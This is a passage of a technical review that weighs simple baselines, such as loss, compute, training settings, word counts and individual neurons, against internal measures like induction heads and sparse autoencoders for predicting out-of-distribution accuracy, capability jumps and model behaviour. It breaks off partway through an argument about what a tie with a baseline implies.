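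*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were strongly correlated across variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task. The correlation held for different architectures, training settings, training-set sizes and training times.

The relationship is usually close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model by one standard deviation, a model with 84% ID accuracy will have 50% OOD accuracy and one with 97.7% will have 84%, so their ranking stays the same even though the first loses more accuracy.

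Drawing the line requires measuring OOD accuracy for at least some models, which requires labeled OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) checks for the line without labels by measuring how often pairs of models agree with each other. When ID and OOD accuracy had a strong linear relationship (R² of at least 0.95), ID and OOD agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. When the relationship was weak for accuracy, it was also weak for agreement. Measuring agreement requires only the inputs, so someone can use it to judge whether to trust ID accuracy as a predictor of OOD accuracy on a new dataset.

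Miller and colleagues already reported weaker correlations for some artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Later researchers found cases in which the correlation is negative:

- *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports inverse correlations on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, among models trained with different random seeds and for different lengths of time.
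- *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) collected 1,000 correctly labelled images that resemble CIFAR-10. For many standard models, an improvement from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10 itself came with a loss of about 20% on these images.
- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies noisy data as another situation in which the usual relationship can fail.

A strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can also hide a negative one on part of the OOD data. Suppose model A has 80% ID accuracy and model B has 90%. On three-quarters of the OOD data, A scores 82% and B scores 80%. On the other quarter, A scores 50% and B scores 80%. Overall, A scores 74% and B scores 80%, so the model with higher ID accuracy seems to generalize better, although it does worse on most of the OOD data.

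Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets in standard benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimization method to select OOD examples on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000, or 77% of them. These are the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower in some of the other datasets:

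| Dataset | OOD examples | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue images, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Drawings and photographs of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Choosing examples to get a negative correlation makes it easier to find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had not used to choose the examples. For the chest X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though weaker, even when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets showed the usual positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subsets aren't simply the hardest examples.

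It is less clear what the selected examples have in common. In the X-ray subset, one group of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common than in the full dataset (68% compared with 61%), a difference hardly large enough for a hospital to recognize the risky cases in advance. Vision-language models with no task-specific training didn't show the negative correlations, and their correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The team warns that this is not evidence of robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both have been unfamiliar to those models, or both in their training data.

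*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy are positively correlated because popular benchmarks rarely include the shifts they were meant to test, which make a shortcut learned from the training data harmful. If so, ID accuracy remains a strong baseline for average performance on ordinary benchmarks, but it is least reliable when a prediction would be most valuable, which is when a shortcut stops working.

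## Capability jumps in language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text. The loss falls fairly smoothly during this stage, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that scaling laws have made it routine to predict a model's final loss from its size and compute budget. Predicting capabilities is still a challenge. One approach is to look for internal structures that form before an ability appears. A simpler approach is to use quantities such as batch size, loss and training compute.

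### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known jump involves induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "Mrs", an induction head attends to the word after the earlier "Mrs" and raises the logit for "Dursley". This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the next one, and the second uses that information to find what followed the current token last time.

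*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases but worse at predicting breaks in a pattern, such as the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

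One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models developed both. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models was only correlational, and some of these models had just 15 checkpoints. The team points out that a third change, such as learning to combine information across layers, could have produced both the induction heads and in-context learning.

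Even if induction heads cause the jump, a structure that forms at the same time as an ability gives little warning of it.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a forecast that someone could make before training starts. They trained 29 models with 50 to 350 million weights and added six from Pythia, a public family with up to 6.9 billion. To detect induction heads, they fed each model 50 random tokens twice. In the second copy, they measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. The point at which this score begins its steep rise is the formation point. A regression on all 35 models gives

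U = e^13.263 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

where U is the number of training steps, B is the batch size in sequences and C is the context length, the number of tokens in a sequence. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, heads should form after about 2,900 steps, or 48 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%.

The team reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed formation points, but this overstates the fit. They calculated it for tokens, which are steps multiplied by batch size and context length, so both settings enter both sides of the comparison. If the equation holds, guessing the same number of steps for every model would correlate almost as well on a logarithmic scale. Their cross-validation is a better test. They fitted the equation to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of steps for the other seven,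 with an R² between 0.77 and 0.93, which is still good for a prediction from two training settings. However, all six Pythia models share one batch size and context length, so when one was held out, the fitting data would usually have included others with the same settings.

Model size had no significant effect, but the 95% confidence interval for its exponent is wide, running from −0.130 to 0.125. Between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights, that allows for almost a twofold difference in either direction. This range covers about two orders of magnitude, not more than three as the team states.

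The equation applies only if induction heads form, and none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In another experiment, the team trained 60 models on artificial text and controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of positions contained a recurring token, heads formed only if the next token also repeated at least 30% of the time. Both rates can be measured in the training text, so this forecast doesn't require looking inside a network either.

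The effect of context length depends on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts make induction heads form later in its setup, the opposite of the result above. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context provides more tokens and repetitions per step but also makes the relevant earlier token harder to find. The extra tokens and repetitions seem to matter more in ordinary text, but the difficulty of finding the relevant token can matter more in tasks built around retrieval.

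### Early warning from the heads

The same study contains a test of whether induction heads give early warning. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the second copy of the random sequence. They used two scores. Accuracy counts a prediction only if the correct token is ranked first, whereas the average rank of the correct token also improves when it moves from 50,257th place to second. They fitted a separate equation to each score, and the equations imply these formation points in training steps:

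| Batch size and context length | Induction heads | Average rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 128 | 10,400 | 9,000 | 48,100 |
| 16 and 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,400 | 9,200 |
| 1,024 and 2,048 (Pythia) | 410 | 320 | 450 |

With small batches, the heads form long before accuracy rises, but they give little or no earlier warning than the average rank, which starts to improve at about the same time as the heads form and is computed from the model's outputs alone. With Pythia's settings, the heads form hardly any earlier than accuracy rises.

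Batch size and context length also predict the rise in accuracy directly. The average R² on held-out models was 0.88 for accuracy and 0.85 for the heads. A developer could therefore predict when a model will learn to continue repeated sequences without examining the attention heads, although the heads help explain how the model does it.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

The gap between average rank and accuracy is an example of a more general argument. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many sudden abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁵:

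| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

When a test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, steady progress on single tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

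A better score can give the early warning of these jumps that an internal measure was supposed to provide. The jumps can still have sudden practical effects, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

The argument doesn't explain the original induction-head result. That jump also appeared as a bump in the training loss, which falls with every small increase in the probability of the correct token.

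A smooth loss curve can also hide a jump in a specific skill. If one token in a thousand requires the skill, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that found sudden gains in specific skills while the average curves stayed smooth. The gains were visible only when the loss was split by type of example.

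### Abilities that appear at a particular loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used average loss as the predictor in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a range of tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including exam questions and school mathematics, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained when they used scores with partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it.

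Loss is therefore a strong baseline to compare any internal measure against, at least among models with the same architecture, tokens and training data. But nobody knows the loss threshold for a new ability until some model has crossed it. The critical norm and the entropy threshold in grokking have the same limitation.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use loss, also called log-perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.76 corresponds to choosing among about 2.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on text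 from its own codebase, so they can't be compared with Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does forecast further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But "transformative" could describe many abilities, so the forecast would be difficult to disprove.

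### Same loss, different capability

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as correct solutions and working code. The loss of the pretrained model can forecast its strength at that stage, but it doesn't measure later gains.

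Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

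GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan chose these cases to show where loss fails, so they don't measure how well it predicts capability in general. But they show that a threshold found in pretrained models may not hold after reinforcement learning.

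Loss has become more informative again for OpenAI's newest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the AI evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to the company's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses though they were released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

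### Training compute as a predictor

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an even simpler baseline. With a fixed training method, more compute gives a lower loss, and a developer can choose the amount in advance. The relationship between compute and capability changes as methods improve, because a later model can reach the same capability with less compute.

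Algorithmic progress may be very fast. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model could match one from two years earlier with a ninth of the compute. The post's estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes improvements after pretraining, is 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, the compute needed would fall to 1/256 in two years. A forecast based only on compute would then badly underestimate what new models can do.

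Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a clarification that the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*, that count includes reinforcement learning, so the figure isn't low because it leaves out a large amount of later training. Outside estimates of compute had generally been too high. Anyone who used them to predict capability was relying on inaccurate compute figures as well as an outdated relationship between compute and capability.

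Better data can account for much of the change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The training data differed, so they couldn't compare the models by loss on one fixed dataset and used the average result on ten benchmarks instead. In this case, compute and loss are both poor standards for comparing models.

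One response is to use the release date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) evaluated six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some predict benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human comparisons. Using the release date requires no computation and accounts for average progress in methods, but only while that progress continues at a similar rate. A change like the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss would make such a forecast inaccurate.

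### Internal measures on the same checkpoints

Some internal structures may give more warning than induction heads do. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which attention patterns that follow grammatical structure developed before a model acquired grammatical rules. But Aoyama and colleagues note that batch size also affects when those patterns appear, so training settings are an obvious baseline for them too. Earlier checkpoints of the same model can also be a strong baseline. In a memorization study described by Biderman and colleagues, intermediate checkpoints predicted what the final model would memorize better than smaller, fully trained models did.

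The induction-head, loss and compute studies described here don't directly compare weight norm with a mechanistic measure as predictors of a language model's abilities. Hoogland and colleagues identified their LLC stages only after each run. Evidence from grokking can't replace such a comparison, because pretraining uses far more varied data and rarely involves a long period of perfect training accuracy. Weight norm may also be an easy baseline to beat in pretraining, where it partly tracks the training step. A baseline combining batch size, context length, training step and loss on the relevant type of example would be harder to beat.

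## Sparse autoencoders, probes and simple predictors of behavior

Training settings and loss can help predict when a language model will gain an ability, but not whether the finished model's answer to a particular question is correct. To predict that, researchers usually examine the model's activations with probes or sparse autoencoders. The simple baselines for these methods include word counts, the model's own confidence and, since late 2026, its individual neurons.

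### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

Probes, which Huang and colleagues used as a baseline, are small classifiers trained on activations. To build one that detects false statements, a researcher runs a model on statements labelled true or false, records the activation vector x at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score

w · x + b

is high for false statements and low for true ones. If the probe also works on new statements, a developer could use it to flag false answers as the model writes them. A simpler method, difference-in-means, sets w to the average activation for positive examples minus the average for negative examples.

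A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels. It is a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + constant

The list often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as x has entries, but most of the strengths z are zero for any x. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using features. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (3, 4). The SAE could combine (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, or use only (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Both options reconstruct x exactly, but the penalty is lower with the single feature.

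Researchers hope that each feature represents one concept, such as legal language or DNA sequences. A language model writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most. If the descriptions are accurate, the active features show which concepts the model being studied is representing, including some that nobody thought to label. Increasing a feature's strength should also push that model's output toward the feature's concept.

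An SAE computes its features from x, so it can't add information. A linear probe could also learn the weights of any single feature directly. SAEs might still help when labelled data is scarce. With 20 labelled examples and thousands of numbers in x, many directions separate the examples by chance. A probe that can use only a few meaningful features might be less likely to pick one of those directions.

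### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used activations at the last token of each prompt in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers fitted directly to the model's activations.

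Researchers with several methods available normally use the one that scores best on validation data. The team therefore compared the test AUROC of that choice with and without SAE probes among the options, to measure how much predictive value the probes add to the baselines. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

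The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, by making one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average advantage at any level of scarcity or imbalance, although they were chosen on up to 40 datasets. Mislabelled training data makes validation scores unreliable, so for that test the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

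It also did worse on average on eight out-of-distribution test sets. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and its out-of-distribution test used French translations of the sentences. One feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. Its description was "mentions of living rooms", but the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A description can therefore fit the texts used to write it but be wrong about new ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a feature for refusing requests, identified on chat data, did not generalize to web text.

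Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why an earlier study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. That study used only one dataset and took each feature's maximum strength over the whole prompt. On 60 tasks, taking the maximum in the same way raised the SAE probes' win rate against the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the team let the baseline combine information from all tokens, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

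### Predictors that never see activations

A text classifier is a useful baseline for a probe because it shows how much of the answer is available without looking inside the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, included one when they compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model toward it. They took 500 concepts from SAE feature descriptions at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The text classifier counts the words in a passage and fits a logistic regression to the counts. These are some of the average results:

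| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection came from its feature descriptions. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of descriptions raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. Still, the feature's AUROC was on average only 0.003 higher than that of word counts, and it was lower at two of the four layers.

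Word counts may do well partly because of how the team made the data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contain a concept, while Gemma wrote the ordinary passages without it. Any difference between the two models' writing, such as word choice or perhaps response length, would help a classifier. The test data reduces this problem by adding passages in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. A probe can use the same differences, so its lead of 0.026 over word counts is better evidence than its AUROC of 0.940 that activations contain information that word counts miss.

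One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, had an even simpler shortcut. One SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space, so a rule that looks only at the last character might also have worked well.

The obvious baseline for predicting whether a model's answer is correct is the model's confidence. In the four shifted tests from Huang and colleagues described earlier, confidence was at least as accurate as a standard probe, although their causal method beat both. Perplexity is computed from the same average log-probability as confidence, so it ranks answers in exactly the reverse order and has the same AUROC once its sign is reversed. Using the total log-probability instead would partly measure answer length. If every token has a probability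 of 0.9, a five-token answer has a total probability of 59% and a 20-token answer has 12%.

Neither AxBench nor Kantamneni and colleagues tested response length or the activation norm ‖x‖, the closest equivalent of the weight norm for a single input. The activation norm would be worth adding because a linear probe can't compute it. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same norm, but a probe without a constant term gives them opposite scores. A probe's score can still depend on the norm, since doubling x doubles w · x. Refitting the probe after rescaling every activation vector to length 1 would show how much of its accuracy came from the norm.

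### Steering with features

AxBench's steering test adds a concept's direction to a model's activations while the model responds to an instruction. A language model then gives the response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score 0.

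The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered worse than the SAE features. Using labels to choose an SAE feature greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. A direction can therefore predict a behavior without being a good way to change it. Li and colleagues found something similar in the question task, where disabling the predictive attention heads had almost no effect.

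Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because the SAE features had poor labels. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored about 0.6 in AxBench. They did worse than prompting. Features chosen at random, with their original labels, scored about as low as SAEs had in AxBench, so the improvement probably comes from the choice of features and labels.

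However, the LoRA score is for AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE score is for a selected set of common topics, so the two aren't directly comparable. Prompting also improved on these topics, which suggests that they were easier, and LoRA might have improved as well. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and they write that AxBench used one strength for all features. But AxBench describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain the difference.

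### Autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored each SAE feature by having a language model describe it and then use the description to judge which marked words in new texts activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, feature scores for the randomized copies overlapped with those for the trained model, even though the copies had learned nothing.

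The scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This suggests that the other random networks scored above chance because they still give a word like "guitar" similar activations wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a "guitar" feature and a language model can describe it accurately. The feature would reflect the text rather than anything the network had learned.

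A different statistic did distinguish trained networks from randomized ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the share of each feature's activation that falls on each distinct token, then took the entropy of those shares. Unlike spectral entropy, this entropy is not divided by log d. A feature that responds only to "guitar" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized networks it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

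Some of the random copies in the experiment drew each matrix's weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The sum of N squared weights is N × (mean² + variance), so these copies had nearly the same weight norm as the trained network. Other copies used Pythia's weights from before training, whose norm can be quite different. The copies with matching norms had SAE statistics closer to those of the trained model, and Heap and colleagues suggest that the norm may be the reason. If so, someone who compares a trained network with its own starting weights could mistake a change of scale for learned structure.

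Random networks don't always score this well. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small Pythia models, and earlier studies of one-layer transformers and transformers trained on chess found clear differences. Chess may differ because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't tied to individual tokens or rare events the way many words are.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. Their motivation was a series of negative results on practical tasks, including AxBench and a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, and the paper summarizes them like this:

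| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The reconstruction score of 0.79 comes from the mildest of three baselines, in which each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This leaves plenty of room for learning, because a unit vector with that cosine can have a component of length 0.6 in a learned direction, while two random vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The rest of the SAE also trains normally. The directions are still random in one sense, since the team counts a cosine of 0.8 as a match in another experiment.

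Stricter baselines did worse on most tests. An SAE with its directions fixed at random values reconstructed 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. An SAE with its encoder (the part that computes the strengths) fixed instead reconstructed 60%, and only about 30% of its features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

Detecting concepts was the exception. At one sparsity setting, an SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and one with a fixed random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and with that many features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The test also uses only the features' strengths, which aren't made random by fixing the directions. The results are therefore a serious criticism of this test, but weaker evidence that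 trained SAEs in general are no better than random ones.

In a synthetic experiment, Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance, but one of them recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, the same designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

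### Finding concepts nobody labelled

Supporters of SAEs can reply that these benchmarks test the wrong use of them. An SAE might reveal an unexpected concept, while a probe can detect only a concept that someone has already named and labelled. AxBench notes that its supervised methods require the concepts to be known in advance.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe such a discovery in a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it also responded to many sentences labelled grammatical, and many of those turned out to be ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On sentences where the vote and the label disagreed, the single feature was more accurate than a probe that used 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression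 on the activations. This may be because a classifier with more adjustable weights can learn more of the labelling errors.

The team discovered the problem through the feature, but later found that logistic regression could also identify the mislabelled sentences. They also found the punctuation shortcut in the ChatGPT task by running the regression on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where its score was highest. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because public websites already describe many of their features. They also split a model's activations into many separate patterns, whereas a classifier gives only one.

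SAEs have outperformed baselines in some practical comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which disabling SAE features stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, more effectively than the baselines did when labelled data was scarce. The evidence for newer designs is mixed. A design called TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features, recovered 99.9% of synthetic features when all were equally common, but 43% when their frequencies varied. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released in 2023 and 2024 and found only a small improvement in probing over time, which was not statistically significant.

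### Neurons as a baseline

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation for these mixtures was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over several neurons. Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which a human evaluator found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

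In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were. For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main function.

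Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide technical support for the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The neurons they study are the hidden units of a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In one model with 35 billion weights, keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token (7.8%) raised the loss by just 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features.

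inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed per token, however, was about twenty times as high in the largest model. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction would therefore have many more neurons to examine, even though a larger share of them could be ignored.

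The percentages may also depend on how neurons are scaled. In many language models, as in ReLU networks, rescaling a neuron can change its activations without changing the network's output. If the test ranks neurons by raw activation, rescaling would change which neurons count as the strongest. Multiplying each activation by the norm of the neuron's outgoing weights would avoid this.

Sparsity does not show that a neuron has a clear meaning, so evidence about what each neuron contributes to the output is more relevant. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the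 fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so descriptions based only on inputs can make neurons seem harder to interpret than they are.

In a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, neurons separated different kinds of geographic information better than SAE features did. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons that they or an AI agent had selected without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. They also steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Neurons are a particularly relevant baseline for SAEs because they require no second network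 and can also reveal behaviors that nobody has labelled.

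## What a tie with a baseline says about an explanation

Word counts detected concepts almost as well as SAE features did, and the weight norm followed grokking about as closely as the LLC did. These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped to use the internal measures as predictors. Their implications for the explanations behind those measures are less clear, because an explanation can be true without improving a forecast.

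### The argument from parity

The argument against crediting the explanation has four steps:

1. An internal measure predicts an outcome, such as test loss, and its developers offer an account of the mechanism involved.
2. A trivial baseline, which needs no such account, predicts the outcome equally well on the same networks.
3. Good predictions support an account only if they would have been less likely had the account been false.
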